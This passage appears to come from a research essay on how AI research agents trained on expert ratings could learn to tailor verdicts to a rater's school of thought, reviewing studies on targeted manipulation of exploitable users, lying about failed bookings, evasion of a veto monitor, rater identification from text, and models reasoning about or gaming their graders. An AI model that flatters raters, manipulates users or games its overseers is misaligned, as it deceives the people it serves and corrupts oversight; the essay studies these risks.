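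Training multiplies the odds of "yes" against "mixed" by exp(β(b − d)), where b is the match bonus and d is the drop in quality that the rater notices. Training therefore favors tailoring when b is larger than d. With a bonus of 0.1 and a noticed drop of 0.3, "yes" falls from 25% to 15%. If the raters notice no drop, any bonus favors tailoring, and a bonus of 0.1 raises "yes" to 39%.

Bonuses of a few per cent of the scale, like most of those in the studies of peer review, should therefore matter little where raters can see that a verdict overreaches. They could matter a lot where raters can't, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that this is the case in much of alignment research. The calculation also assumes that the raters' perception stays constant, but an agent could learn to write the overreaching report more persuasively, which would shrink d during training.

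With a bonus of 0.5 and the overreach noticed, light training makes "mixed" reports more common, because it removes the "no" reports that School A raters dislike most. The share of "mixed" reports peaks at about 55% when β is near 1.4, then falls to 21% at β = 10 as "yes" reports replace them. A developer who checked accuracy early would see it improving and could miss the problem.

Individual raters may not look biased either. Under a Bradley–Terry model, a School A rater with this bonus prefers "yes" to "mixed" in 55% of comparisons, against 43% for a rater with no bonus. Few audits of a single expert's choices would detect a difference that small. But training with pressure β raises the rater's odds to the power β, so at β = 5, odds of 1.22 to 1 multiply the agent's odds of answering "yes" rather than "mixed" by 2.7.

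The effect can also occur without training. If an agent drafts four reports and a School A rater keeps the one they rate highest, the rater will keep a "yes" report whenever there is one, which is 68% of the time. A rater without a match bonus would keep a "mixed" report 94% of the time.

These numbers show the direction of the effect but not its size, because no one knows which β corresponds to a real training run for research agents, and real rewards vary with much more than the verdict.

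### Yes-men in firms

Economists have studied the same incentive in human subordinates. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have a reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion whenever the supervisor's judgement determines their pay. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic model. A boss needs to estimate some quantity X, such as the best value for a design parameter. A worker can produce an estimate S, which is more accurate the harder the worker tries, and the boss has a rougher estimate B. If nobody will ever learn more about X, the boss can only reward effort by paying more when S is close to B, which gives the worker a reason to find out what the boss thinks.

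A simplified version with normally distributed errors, which is not Prendergast's, shows how far this can distort a report. Suppose the worker's estimate has an error variance of 1 and the boss's has a variance of 4. The worker also gets a hint of the boss's view, B, with an error variance of 1, and knows nothing else about X. The report that best estimates X puts 5/6 of its weight on the worker's own finding and 1/6 on the hint. The report that lands closest to B puts 1/6 on the finding and 5/6 on the hint.

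Some deference is reasonable in this example because the boss's opinion is evidence, but the pay scheme makes the worker defer five times as much as the evidence justifies. The worker just repeats the boss's view if the hint is perfect and reports the finding honestly if there is no hint.

Nobody in this model is biased. The boss pays for closeness to their own view only because no better measure exists. Research raters could give a match bonus in the same way, if an expert who sincerely finds School A's arguments convincing treats an answer that agrees with School A as a sign of competent work. Recruiting fair-minded raters would not remove this bonus.

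Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. The equivalent in training is to lower β, which sacrifices some of the improvement that ratings can bring. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel (1993) similarly predict that when supervisors play favourites, firms will make pay less sensitive to performance and rely on bureaucratic rules. A fixed rubric for scoring research is an example of such a rule.

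Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute that the trade-off is unavoidable. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, they prove that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and truthful reports. A better-designed reward might do the same for agents. But a contract relies on the worker understanding its terms and planning accordingly, while an agent in training responds to the scores it receives, including those that raters give by mistake.

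The Overcoming Bias post objects instead that a boss in Prendergast's position should hide the estimate until the worker has reported, since revealing it removes the worker's incentive to find anything out. Yet real bosses surrounded by yes-men tend to make their opinions plain. The post suggests that they do so because their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Experts on a rating panel could likewise make their opinions plain if the developer evaluated each expert by agreement with the others.

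*Yes-Men in Tournaments*, by Nyman and Cummins, models a setting closer to the one in which reward models learn. Employees compete for promotion, much as two reports compete for a rater's choice. In the model, employees become yes-men when the supervisor starts with a strong opinion and gets little information afterwards. Alignment research often meets both conditions, since its schools hold firm views and decisive experiments are rare.

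The analogy with human subordinates fails in a few ways. A yes-man knows what he found and decides to report something else. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) describes human sycophancy in general as deliberate and goal-directed, and AI sycophancy as a product of training data and objectives that favour agreement. An agent may therefore tailor its verdicts without ever having formed an honest one, and asking it what it really thinks may not help. Workers also have reputations and professional pride that encourage honesty. An agent's closest equivalent is its base policy, which may already be sycophantic. Finally, a developer can deploy thousands of copies of an agent that has learned to please one kind of rater, whereas a yes-man serves one boss.

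### Separate models and shared models

An agent can learn a school's verdicts by two routes, and only one of them requires it to know who is rating.

A developer can train a separate model for each school. A company might do this deliberately by offering experts an agent fitted to their own ratings, as Gu and colleagues did with individual raters' tastes. A laboratory might do it by accident if it recruits raters from its own staff and collaborators. Because every score comes from the same school, the agent learns to give that school's verdict to everyone, without needing a cue in the prompt. People inside the laboratory may not notice, since those who review the agent's work share its leaning. Comparing it with an agent from a rival laboratory would expose the difference. A mixed panel can have much the same effect if one school dominates it, which Byrnes's account of the field suggests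 would happen in alignment.

Alternatively, a developer can train one model on ratings from several schools. If nothing reveals the rater's school, the agent can respond only to the average reward, in which opposing bonuses partly cancel. If a cue does reveal it, that cue becomes part of the prompt x, and the formula applies separately to each kind of prompt. With the numbers above, the agent would write "yes" in 57% of reports for School A raters and "no" in 57% of reports for School B raters.

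This second kind of agent is harder to detect with summary statistics. Suppose half of its raters belong to each school and it always recognises a rater's school. Across all its reports it would write "yes" 29% of the time, "mixed" 42% and "no" 29%, compared with 25%, 50% and 25% before training. Someone who looked only at these totals would see a balanced agent that had become slightly more decisive.

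Under the formula, the agent can learn to tailor to a school however rare it is, because each kind of prompt has its own optimum. The formula doesn't show whether real training finds those separate optima when one group is rare. The best evidence on that comes from a 2024 experiment.

### Training on exploitable users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chat assistant on approval from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Language models played the users and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. In each round, the team treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the assistant on both, and used the updated assistant in the next round.

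The experiments used four settings. In the first, users discussed a problem such as gambling or drug use with a therapy chatbot. In the second, they asked the assistant to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. In the third, they wanted advice on whether to try something risky, and in the fourth, they asked political questions that hinted at their views. When all users rewarded bad behaviour, the assistant learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged addictive behaviour, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political opinions. Harmful behaviour also emerged in versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters.

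Real users would not all reward bad advice, so the team reran the therapy setting with two kinds of user. Exploitable users, whom a short profile in the prompt described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it encouraged their harmful habits. The others, described as independent, did not. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot still learned to encourage those users' habits while advising everyone else properly, and the effect showed little sign of weakening at that share.

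The team also tried signals less obvious than telling the assistant that a user is gullible, with half of the users exploitable. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the rest. The assistant learned to treat the two groups differently even faster than before, perhaps because words like "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the assistant could tell users apart only by their replies. It made many mistakes but still treated the groups differently, giving harmful advice in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% with the others.

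The colour result is the most relevant to schools of thought because the cue had nothing to do with the subject and acquired its meaning entirely from the ratings. An agent could tailor its verdicts without understanding the dispute between School A and School B, as long as some feature of the prompt correlated with higher scores for one verdict.

The team tried two ways of preventing the harm. First, they mixed standard safety data into each round of training, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm but improved the assistant's scores on standard tests, which made a harmful model look safer. Second, they had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, veto harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of the veto: a general instruction, a written list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and using vetoed conversations as negative examples.

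Vetoes often reduced the harm, but none of the variants clearly beat the others. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of travelling instead. The veto model missed this subtler tactic, even though it was shown the failed tool calls and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception. In the therapy and political settings, the vetoes removed the worst conversations, but the assistant learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Similarly, if a filter removed blatantly partisan research reports, an agent could still learn selective emphasis from the rest.

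Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. The assistant trained with users of whom 2% were exploitable scored the same as the original model. When the team asked a trained assistant to reason in writing before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although they had never trained it on written reasoning. A research agent might likewise produce a thoughtful argument for each school's verdict.

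Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2% result. More recent work suggests that targeting still occurs in some models but not all. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) measured how 15 models, some of them recent, treat vulnerable users and a control group. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol pushed users in at most 2.1% of cases under any test condition, while the rate for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash ranged from 8% to 89%. The study measured finished models, so it can't show whether training on users' approval caused the behaviour.

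Several differences make it hard to say how far the 2024 result applies to research agents. The users were simulated, and the team had instructed some of them to reward bad advice, so the experiment shows how training responds to such rewards but doesn't measure how much real raters reward tailored work. The harmful advice was also extreme, and safety training had already taught the assistant to avoid it. Safety training rarely teaches a model which side to take on a disputed research question, so biased ratings might produce a subtle tilt toward one school more easily. On the other hand, an expert who reads a report closely is harder to please than a simulated user who wants permission to gamble.

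The most important difference, which Williams and colleagues point out, is that a model normally knows nothing about the paid annotator who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. The main exception they name is annotators who talk with the model themselves and reveal something about who they are. An expert who poses a research question, comments on a draft and then scores the result is in the same position.

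## How an agent can tell which school is rating it

A research agent can pick up several cues about its rater's school of thought. Raters seldom give these cues on purpose, and most come with material the agent needs for its work.

### The cues

| Cue | How it reaches the agent | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Name or profile | The prompt, or account details that the software adds | The published positions of a known researcher |
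| Memory of earlier conversations | A transcript or summary that the system adds to each new task | Opinions the rater has voiced over weeks |
| Comments on earlier drafts | Feedback that the agent must use to revise | What the rater objects to, in the rater's own words |
| Reading list | Papers the rater attaches as background | Which authors the rater trusts |
| Fixed pairing | The same rater scores the same agent or project every time | Which verdicts score well in that setting |
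| Research question | The task itself | Which problems the rater thinks worth studying |

Software can reveal a rater's identity without the rater noticing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, describe an early run in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to say who wrote a text. The account holder had written it, and the agent quoted their email address in its answer.

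Comments on drafts can give an agent both evidence about its work and cues to the rater's school. If a rater points out a missing control condition, the agent has good reason to add one, whoever the rater is. If the rater complains that the report ignores models cleverer than their overseers, the agent learns about a gap in the report and also that the rater may belong to School B.

If one expert scores every report on a project, the agent doesn't have to infer anything about the rater. Any constant feature of the project, such as a folder name or a template, can come to predict that expert's scores. The favourite colours in the experiment by Williams and colleagues worked the same way.

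The research question is the hardest cue to remove. A School A rater might ask how much an oversight method reduces errors across several generations of models, while a School B rater might ask whether a model that understood the method could defeat it.

### How sure the agent has to be

A cue can be useful to an agent without being conclusive. In the invented example, "yes" earns 1.2 from a School A rater and 0.2 from a School B rater, while "mixed" earns 1.0 from both. If q is the probability that the rater belongs to School A, the average reward for "yes" is

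1.2q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + q

"Yes" therefore scores higher on average than "mixed" only when q is above 0.8. If raters don't notice that a "yes" verdict overreaches, its average becomes 0.5 + q, and it beats "mixed" whenever q is above 0.5. Tailoring then raises the agent's average rating even if its guess about the rater's school is weak.

Weak cues also add up. Suppose half of the raters belong to each school, and a given kind of paper is twice as likely to appear on a School A rater's reading list as on a School B rater's. One such paper raises q from 50% to 67%, two raise it to 80% and three to 89%. This assumes the cues are independent, which overstates the effect of the second and third papers, since someone who lists one paper from a school will probably list others.

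The mix of raters matters too. If 80% of a panel belongs to School A, q is 0.8 before the agent sees any cue. For a School B rater on that panel, the agent would need more than four such cues before "no" had a higher expected score than "mixed". Raters from a minority school would therefore get less work tailored to their views than majority raters would, and more work that leans toward the majority view.

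### Recognising a person or a group from text

The newest models can often tell who wrote a peer review, which is much like a rater's comments on a draft. Desai's team gave models one text at a time and asked them to name its author without web access, tools or a list of candidates. Their largest test used 15,136 reviews from ICML 2020, one of the two conferences in the citation study by Stelmakh and colleagues. ICML never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Gemini 4 Argon for 38% and GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%.

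Reviewers who cite their own work are easier to identify. In a separate set of 1,559 published reviews, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 80% of those with a self-citation and 17% of the others. The content of a review can also help identify its author. Fable 5.2 correctly named one reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* partly from the reviewer's specialist reading of the Easterlin paradox, a long dispute about whether economic growth makes people happier. An agent trying to please a rater would need to make the opposite inference, from the rater's identity to their position in a debate.

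A model identifies writers much more accurately when it is already familiar with them. When Desai and colleagues had Fable 5.2 rate its familiarity with each ICML reviewer from 0 to 3, it named the author of 76% of reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0. So an established researcher is much easier to recognise than an unknown contractor. Writers of short comments are also harder to identify. In a set of private reviews from six volunteers, Fable 5.2 identified the writers of 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, which are senior reviewers' much shorter summaries of the other reviews.

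Much of the information comes from writing style. After Gemini 4 Argon reworded the private reviews to disguise their authors, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon fell from about 41% to about 15%. The models' confidence is also some guide to whether they are right. On the published texts, Fable 5.2 was correct 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence. An agent with the same ability could tailor its verdict when it was fairly sure of the rater and give a cautious one otherwise.

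Those tests put agents at a disadvantage, because a real research agent can usually search the web. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that agents working alone on the open web can already match some pseudonymous accounts to real people.

Research questions also reveal their authors, though less reliably. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a model a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors, four of them experts on related topics. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, picked the true author 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Twenty graduate researchers were right 11% of the time. Since they did worse than chance, it is fairer to compare the model with guessing than with them.

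Topic accounts for much of this. At a given level of confidence, the model's shortlist included the true author 84% of the time when the other candidates came from unrelated fields, but only 52–62% of the time when they were close colleagues. Rival schools within alignment often study neighbouring problems, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. The way a researcher frames a problem still helps identify them. When Desai's team gave Opus 5.5 five keywords from a recent paper and asked for two people who worked on the problem, it named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases, compared with 53% when it was given the title and abstract. The sample was only 34 papers, and an abstract also contains methods and findings that a bare question would not.

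All of these studies concern individuals. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, studied group membership, which is closer to belonging to a school. They chose about 2,000 Reddit users popular in either a conservative or a Democratic forum, and collected up to 100 recent comments from each, across all forums. GPT-4o then guessed each user's side from their comments in one forum at a time and reported its confidence.

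The researchers scored the guesses with F1, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance in this test. GPT-4o scored 0.61 when guessing from a single forum on a non-political subject. When they combined its most confident guesses for each user, it reached 0.80, placing roughly four users in five correctly. Some of the useful words were cultural references that have become political, such as Tesla and Taylor Swift. Subjects close to politics revealed more than distant ones. On a debating site where users had stated their party, posts about religion revealed it almost as well as posts about politics (0.74 against 0.75).

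Similarly, a rater might reveal their school through remarks on subjects related to the disputed one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better. However, the users were unusually clear cases, because Lee and colleagues had selected people whom fellow partisans approved of.

### Acting on what the agent knows

An agent that can recognise a rater may still not use that information. The most direct evidence on this comes from *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026). For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave these chat histories to several models and compared the answers with those the same models gave without any history.

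The team measured two behaviours. Agreement sycophancy means flattering the user or approving of what they did. To test it, the team took ten situations from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and asked the models for advice as though the student were the poster. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not hint that the student was at fault. Perspective sycophancy means explaining a subject from the user's point of view, which is much closer to tailoring a research report. The team tested this by asking two models to explain a possible US government policy on each of ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes. Students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their politics.

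Context often raised agreement, but the amount depended on the model and the type of context. A short profile that a model had distilled from the student's conversations raised agreement by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, from a baseline of 30%. It raised agreement by 33 points in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Full conversation histories had smaller effects on these three models, of 12, 2 and 4 points respectively. In Llama 4 Scout, full histories raised agreement by 25 points, while profiles made no significant difference. Neither type of context significantly changed agreement in GPT 5.1.

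Some of this increase did not depend on information about the user. Unrelated conversations with no personal details raised agreement by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. So if adding a rater's profile to an agent's prompt increases agreement, an experimenter can't conclude that the agent used the profile without also testing a control prompt that contains unrelated text of the same length.

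Perspective sycophancy depended on knowing the user, and context alone made no significant difference. Jain and colleagues also asked each model to guess the student's politics. Students rated the guess at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases for GPT 4.1 Mini and 45% for Claude Sonnet 4. Explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher on matching the student's views when the model's guess was very accurate than when it made no guess.

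If research agents behaved similarly, blurring the cues to a rater's school would reduce tailoring. The evidence is modest, though. The study covered two models and a few dozen students, and it did not randomize the accuracy of the guesses. The students also rated both the guess and the explanations, so people who rate everything generously could account for part of the link.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for sources of sycophancy in the human ratings used for training, the rubrics that AI judges apply, and the personal information that a deployed model receives. They counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses something it should correct or qualify. They measured each source separately, so they did not follow one model from ratings to personalised behaviour.

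In three collections of human ratings, people chose the more agreeable of two responses more often, but by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The gap was often largest where agreement was justified. On contested moral claims, which resemble disputes between schools more than factual errors do, the gap was 19.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the response they prefer. It was only 3.3 points in Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values across five countries. Who the raters are and what instructions they get therefore make a large difference.

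The team trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against AI judges whose rubrics either emphasised or played down a quality such as supportiveness or social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, against 36.9% for those trained to play them down. The difference had been 0.3 points at step 10. The researchers had picked 20 qualities that seemed likely to cause inappropriate agreement, and 20 random ones had effects in both directions. Still, a rubric can reward agreement without mentioning it, and a school's standards for good research might similarly reward the conclusions it favours.

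Personal information had the largest effect of the three. The team wrote 3,298 challenging messages, each for a particular fictional user, and gave them to 14 models. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, which suggests the models were responding to the fit between person and message.

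The effect was weaker when the profile was further from the message. With about 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical conversation between them, agreement was only 2.4 points above the baseline. Research agents read long documents and run many experiments before they write up their results, so a name given at the start of a task may matter less by the end. A rater's comments on the latest draft come much closer to the final verdict.

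The 7-point average is well below the largest effects that Jain and colleagues found, perhaps because their prompt told models to personalise their answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found slightly less agreement after long impersonal conversations. The two teams used different models, tasks and judges, so the size of these effects in a research agent is hard to predict. Neither study trained a model on a particular person's ratings, and such training could make a model far more responsive to personal cues.

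### Reasoning about the grader

An automated grader often scores agents in training, and some agents reason openly about what it rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this grader-reasoning. In one of their examples, a user asks for an odd number, but data attached to the task shows that the grader rewards even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through training explicitly set the request aside to earn the grader's reward.

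The researchers chose that transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is. On tests designed to elicit the behaviour, two such versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to please it in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also changed what models believed about their graders, to see whether the models' behaviour changed too. Other companies' models show similar signs. Early in its training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted its output to match.

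In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya use a broader term, metagaming, for any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task as described. They followed o3 through a stage of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. Over that stage, o3 went from mentioning that it was in an alignment test in 2% of such tests to doing so in 20.6%. It never mentioned this in capability tests, but broader metagaming rose in both kinds. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, because metagaming also became more common in a test where reasoning length barely changed.

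Training after that stage, including safety training, had mixed effects. By release, metagaming had fallen from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in a test that tempts the model to falsify logs. It fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% in an impossible coding task, and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a test of deliberate underperformance. Even the large fall is hard to interpret, because the model may have stopped reasoning about its graders or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

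Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of its staff's conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a separate sample of ChatGPT's replies. Anthropic's models may also reason about grading mainly during training. According to a summary by Digital Applied (2026) of the system card for Claude Fable 5, the model was privately aware of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where cheating was a high risk, compared with about 3% in deployment. This awareness affected caveats and other presentation more than the code. A research agent that learned the same habit might hedge its verdict differently without changing its analysis.

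Thinking about a grader is not necessarily a fault. A student tries to work out what the examiner is asking for, and a model that receives a vague request has to guess who wrote it and why. Schoen and Nitishinskaya accept that metagaming does no harm in itself, and they found it alongside both good and bad behaviour. But in many of their alignment tests, the rate of bad behaviour rose or stayed high even where metagaming was common.

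OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reserves the term "oversight gaming" for cases in which a model acts on its reasoning about grading in a way that undermines what the evaluation result is supposed to mean. A research agent that adds a control condition because it expects a reviewer to want one isn't gaming oversight, since the change improves the study, but an agent that writes "yes" because the reviewer belongs to School A is, since it makes the reviewer's score useless as a measure of the research. The card also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If a model never mentions the rater there, that is only weak evidence that the rater didn't influence it.

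### From political sides to research schools

None of these experiments asked a model to identify a research school. Lee's team had two large, well-defined sides and many comments from each user, but schools of alignment research are small and have unclear borders, and many researchers hold a mixture of views. A rater may also leave only a few comments on a draft. Pleasing a school also takes more than knowing what a typical grader wants. A coding agent can often satisfy any grader by passing its tests, but an agent trying to please a school must also know which conclusions that school prefers on the question at hand.

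Yet alignment researchers may be easier to place in a school than most. Many publish arguments under their own names on public forums, and Desai's results suggest that such people are the most recognisable. If an agent identifies a rater, it may recall the rater's school as it would any other fact about a public figure. It would still get some raters wrong, since researchers can change their minds after a model's training data ends.

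The closest evidence of this kind concerns GPT-5. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly recognised that it was being tested but named the wrong organisation as the tester, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Schoen and Nitishinskaya saw a similar habit in their own tests, where the model mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI" and seemed to use the name for almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. These models guessed which part of the field was testing them, but imprecisely. A research agent that guessed this loosely would often tailor its work to the wrong school and lose reward. Training would then favour either better guesses or a verdict that raters from both schools could accept.

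## What changes in the research: wording, citations, analysis and verdict

An agent that has guessed its rater's school of thought can tailor its wording, citations, analysis or verdict to it. Researchers have tested most of these, mainly on social science questions, by writing a favoured view into the agent's prompt.

### Wording and emphasis

A report's tone can shift while its facts stay correct. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) measured the two separately. They gave an unnamed language model a summary of an experiment's statistics and asked it to explain what the results showed. They had invented the statistics to fit one of four patterns: a real effect, an apparent effect explained by another variable, a null result (no effect found) from a study large enough to detect one, and a null result from a study of 24 cases, too few to tell.

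Each summary came with one of four instructions: give a balanced description, be strictly honest, be as critical as possible and look only for weaknesses, or build the strongest evidence-based case that the findings mattered. None asked for a false statement. The researchers collected 30 responses for each combination, 480 in all. A judge model that knew the correct interpretation marked whether each response reached a wrong conclusion and whether its tone was slanted. For each combination, the table gives the percentage of responses with a wrong conclusion, followed by the percentage with a slanted tone.

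| Data | Balanced | Strictly honest | Find support | Find fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 3 / 47 | 97 / 100 |
| Effect explained away | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 13 | 0 / 83 |
| Null, large study | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 90 | 7 / 100 |
| Null, small study | 3 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 100 / 97 | 70 / 100 |

Tone changed much more often than conclusions did. The instruction to find fault slanted the tone of at least 83% of responses, whatever the data showed. When the effect was real, the instruction also raised the number of hedging words per response from 4.6 to 9.6.

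Wrong conclusions were concentrated in a few cells. When the model had to find fault with a real effect, it called the numbers suspect rather than denying them, for example because the sample was small or the effects were too uniform across tasks. Every response was wrong in the cell that asked the model to make the best of a null result from a tiny study, but the error wasn't flattery. The model declined to claim an effect and instead concluded that there was none, which 24 cases can't establish. Only 5 of the 480 responses presented a result more favourably than the data allowed.

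The model was therefore much easier to push toward doubt than toward belief. If research agents share this asymmetry, a School B rater, who doubts that today's results carry over to stronger models, would get a more distorted report than a School A rater. But some of the asymmetry probably arose because the model was following instructions of unequal strength. The instruction to find fault forbade positive interpretations, while the instruction to find support still asked for a case based on evidence.

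The experiment has other weak points. It tested only one model, and another model did all the judging. The judge's instructions defined a tone shift as one that leaves the conclusion correct, but the judge also marked a slanted tone in responses with wrong conclusions, so the tone figures in those cells measure slant in general. The tested model saw only a finished summary, so it could not choose the analysis.

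### Citations

Human reviewers give slightly higher scores to papers that cite them, so an agent could score higher by citing the literature of a rater's school. Nobody appears to have tested whether research agents do this. The closest evidence is about generative search engines, which answer questions and cite web pages as sources.

*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) compared the sources that three models cited for users of different political ideologies in two countries. The questions were about political parties and had definite answers. The user's ideology had no consistent effect on the citations, which varied with the model and the party the question was about.

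Older audits of ordinary search engines found a similar pattern. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reviews these audits and reports that Google tends to show more left-leaning sources, whatever the user's politics. But users word their queries differently, and politically slanted queries return slanted results.

If research agents behave like search engines, a rater's school would affect the reference list mainly through the wording of the question. A question about error rates across model generations will turn up experimental papers, and one about whether a model could defeat its overseers will turn up theoretical ones. The agent could cite one school's literature without forming any view about the rater. This wouldn't be tailoring, because the agent would be answering a different question, but a reader who saw only the report might be misled in the same way.

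The comparison with search engines is loose. Few pages are suitable sources for a question with a definite answer, whereas a report on a contested question can draw on dozens of papers. A research agent also decides how to describe each source. It could cite every relevant paper for each rater but briefly dismiss the ones that rater would disagree with, and a count of citations would miss this. A researcher could test for this by giving an agent a fixed library with papers from both schools, changing only the description of the rater, and comparing which papers it cites and what it writes about them.

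### Analysis

Researchers can analyze most data in several reasonable ways. Someone studying whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state must choose a measure of immigration, a set of countries, a statistical method and control variables. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths, because each choice leads to others and different choices can produce different conclusions.

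Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether giving an agent a belief changes how it analyses data. They chose four disputed questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, they wrote two opposing beliefs and gave each belief to 20 agents running on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. The prompts also told every agent to analyse the data rigorously, and none asked for a particular result.

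Each agent worked in ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results so far and decided what to try next. At the end it chose one of its 100 models as its main finding. A separate reviewer agent screened the reports for serious errors, and the results below come from the reports that passed.

On the immigration question, the agents estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of agents with opposing beliefs differed by 2.0 percentage points. When 42 independent teams of researchers had earlier analysed the same survey data, the average estimates of teams with opposing views on immigration differed by 2.8 points, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. Opposing beliefs also led to diverging estimates on the other three questions, but the study had no human teams to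 compare them with.

Agents with opposing beliefs still ended up 0.8 points apart after Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which destroyed any link with attitudes to welfare. The agents differed even more in how certain their results looked. The gap between the two sides' z-scores (an estimate divided by its standard error) was nearly nine times the gap between the human teams.

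The agents logged every model they fitted, so the team could see where the gap came from. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. Their average results then drifted apart over the next nine rounds as they explored different kinds of model. The gap widened again when the agents chose a main finding, because they tended to pick a result closer to their belief than their last round's average. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

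The agents' measures of immigration show how exploration worked. Analyses that used the flow of new arrivals had about five times the odds of finding that immigration raises support for welfare, while those that used the stock of foreign-born residents had about a ninth of the odds. The odds of using flows were 2.2 times as high for agents with pro-immigration beliefs as for anti-immigration agents, who used stocks more. Across all recorded choices, pro-immigration agents favoured those that tended to give more positive results (a correlation of 0.72).

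The agents' notes show how this could happen without obvious misconduct. Two agents with opposing beliefs ran almost the same simple regression and got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took them as consistent evidence that immigration lowers support. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result and decided to add country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself over time.

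That objection was reasonable, and a neutral analyst might have raised it too. But the agent whose side the result supported had no reason to look for a problem. The pro-immigration agent's remedy didn't favour its side, since models with country fixed effects were on average less likely to give a positive estimate. The agent rejected a result that went against its side and kept looking, apparently without being able to predict which choice would help.

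An agent that tests an oversight method has similar freedom in choosing which models to test, how hard to attack the method, which failures to count and when to stop. It might treat the method's first failure as a bug in the set-up if it expects the method to work, or as a finding if it expects the method to fail.

### Verdict

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, studied the same immigration question with data from the same survey programme and got a different result. They ran each of two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times under each of three prompts. In each run, the agent wrote a plan, fitted as many models as it chose, and wrote a conclusion that either supported or did not support the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy.

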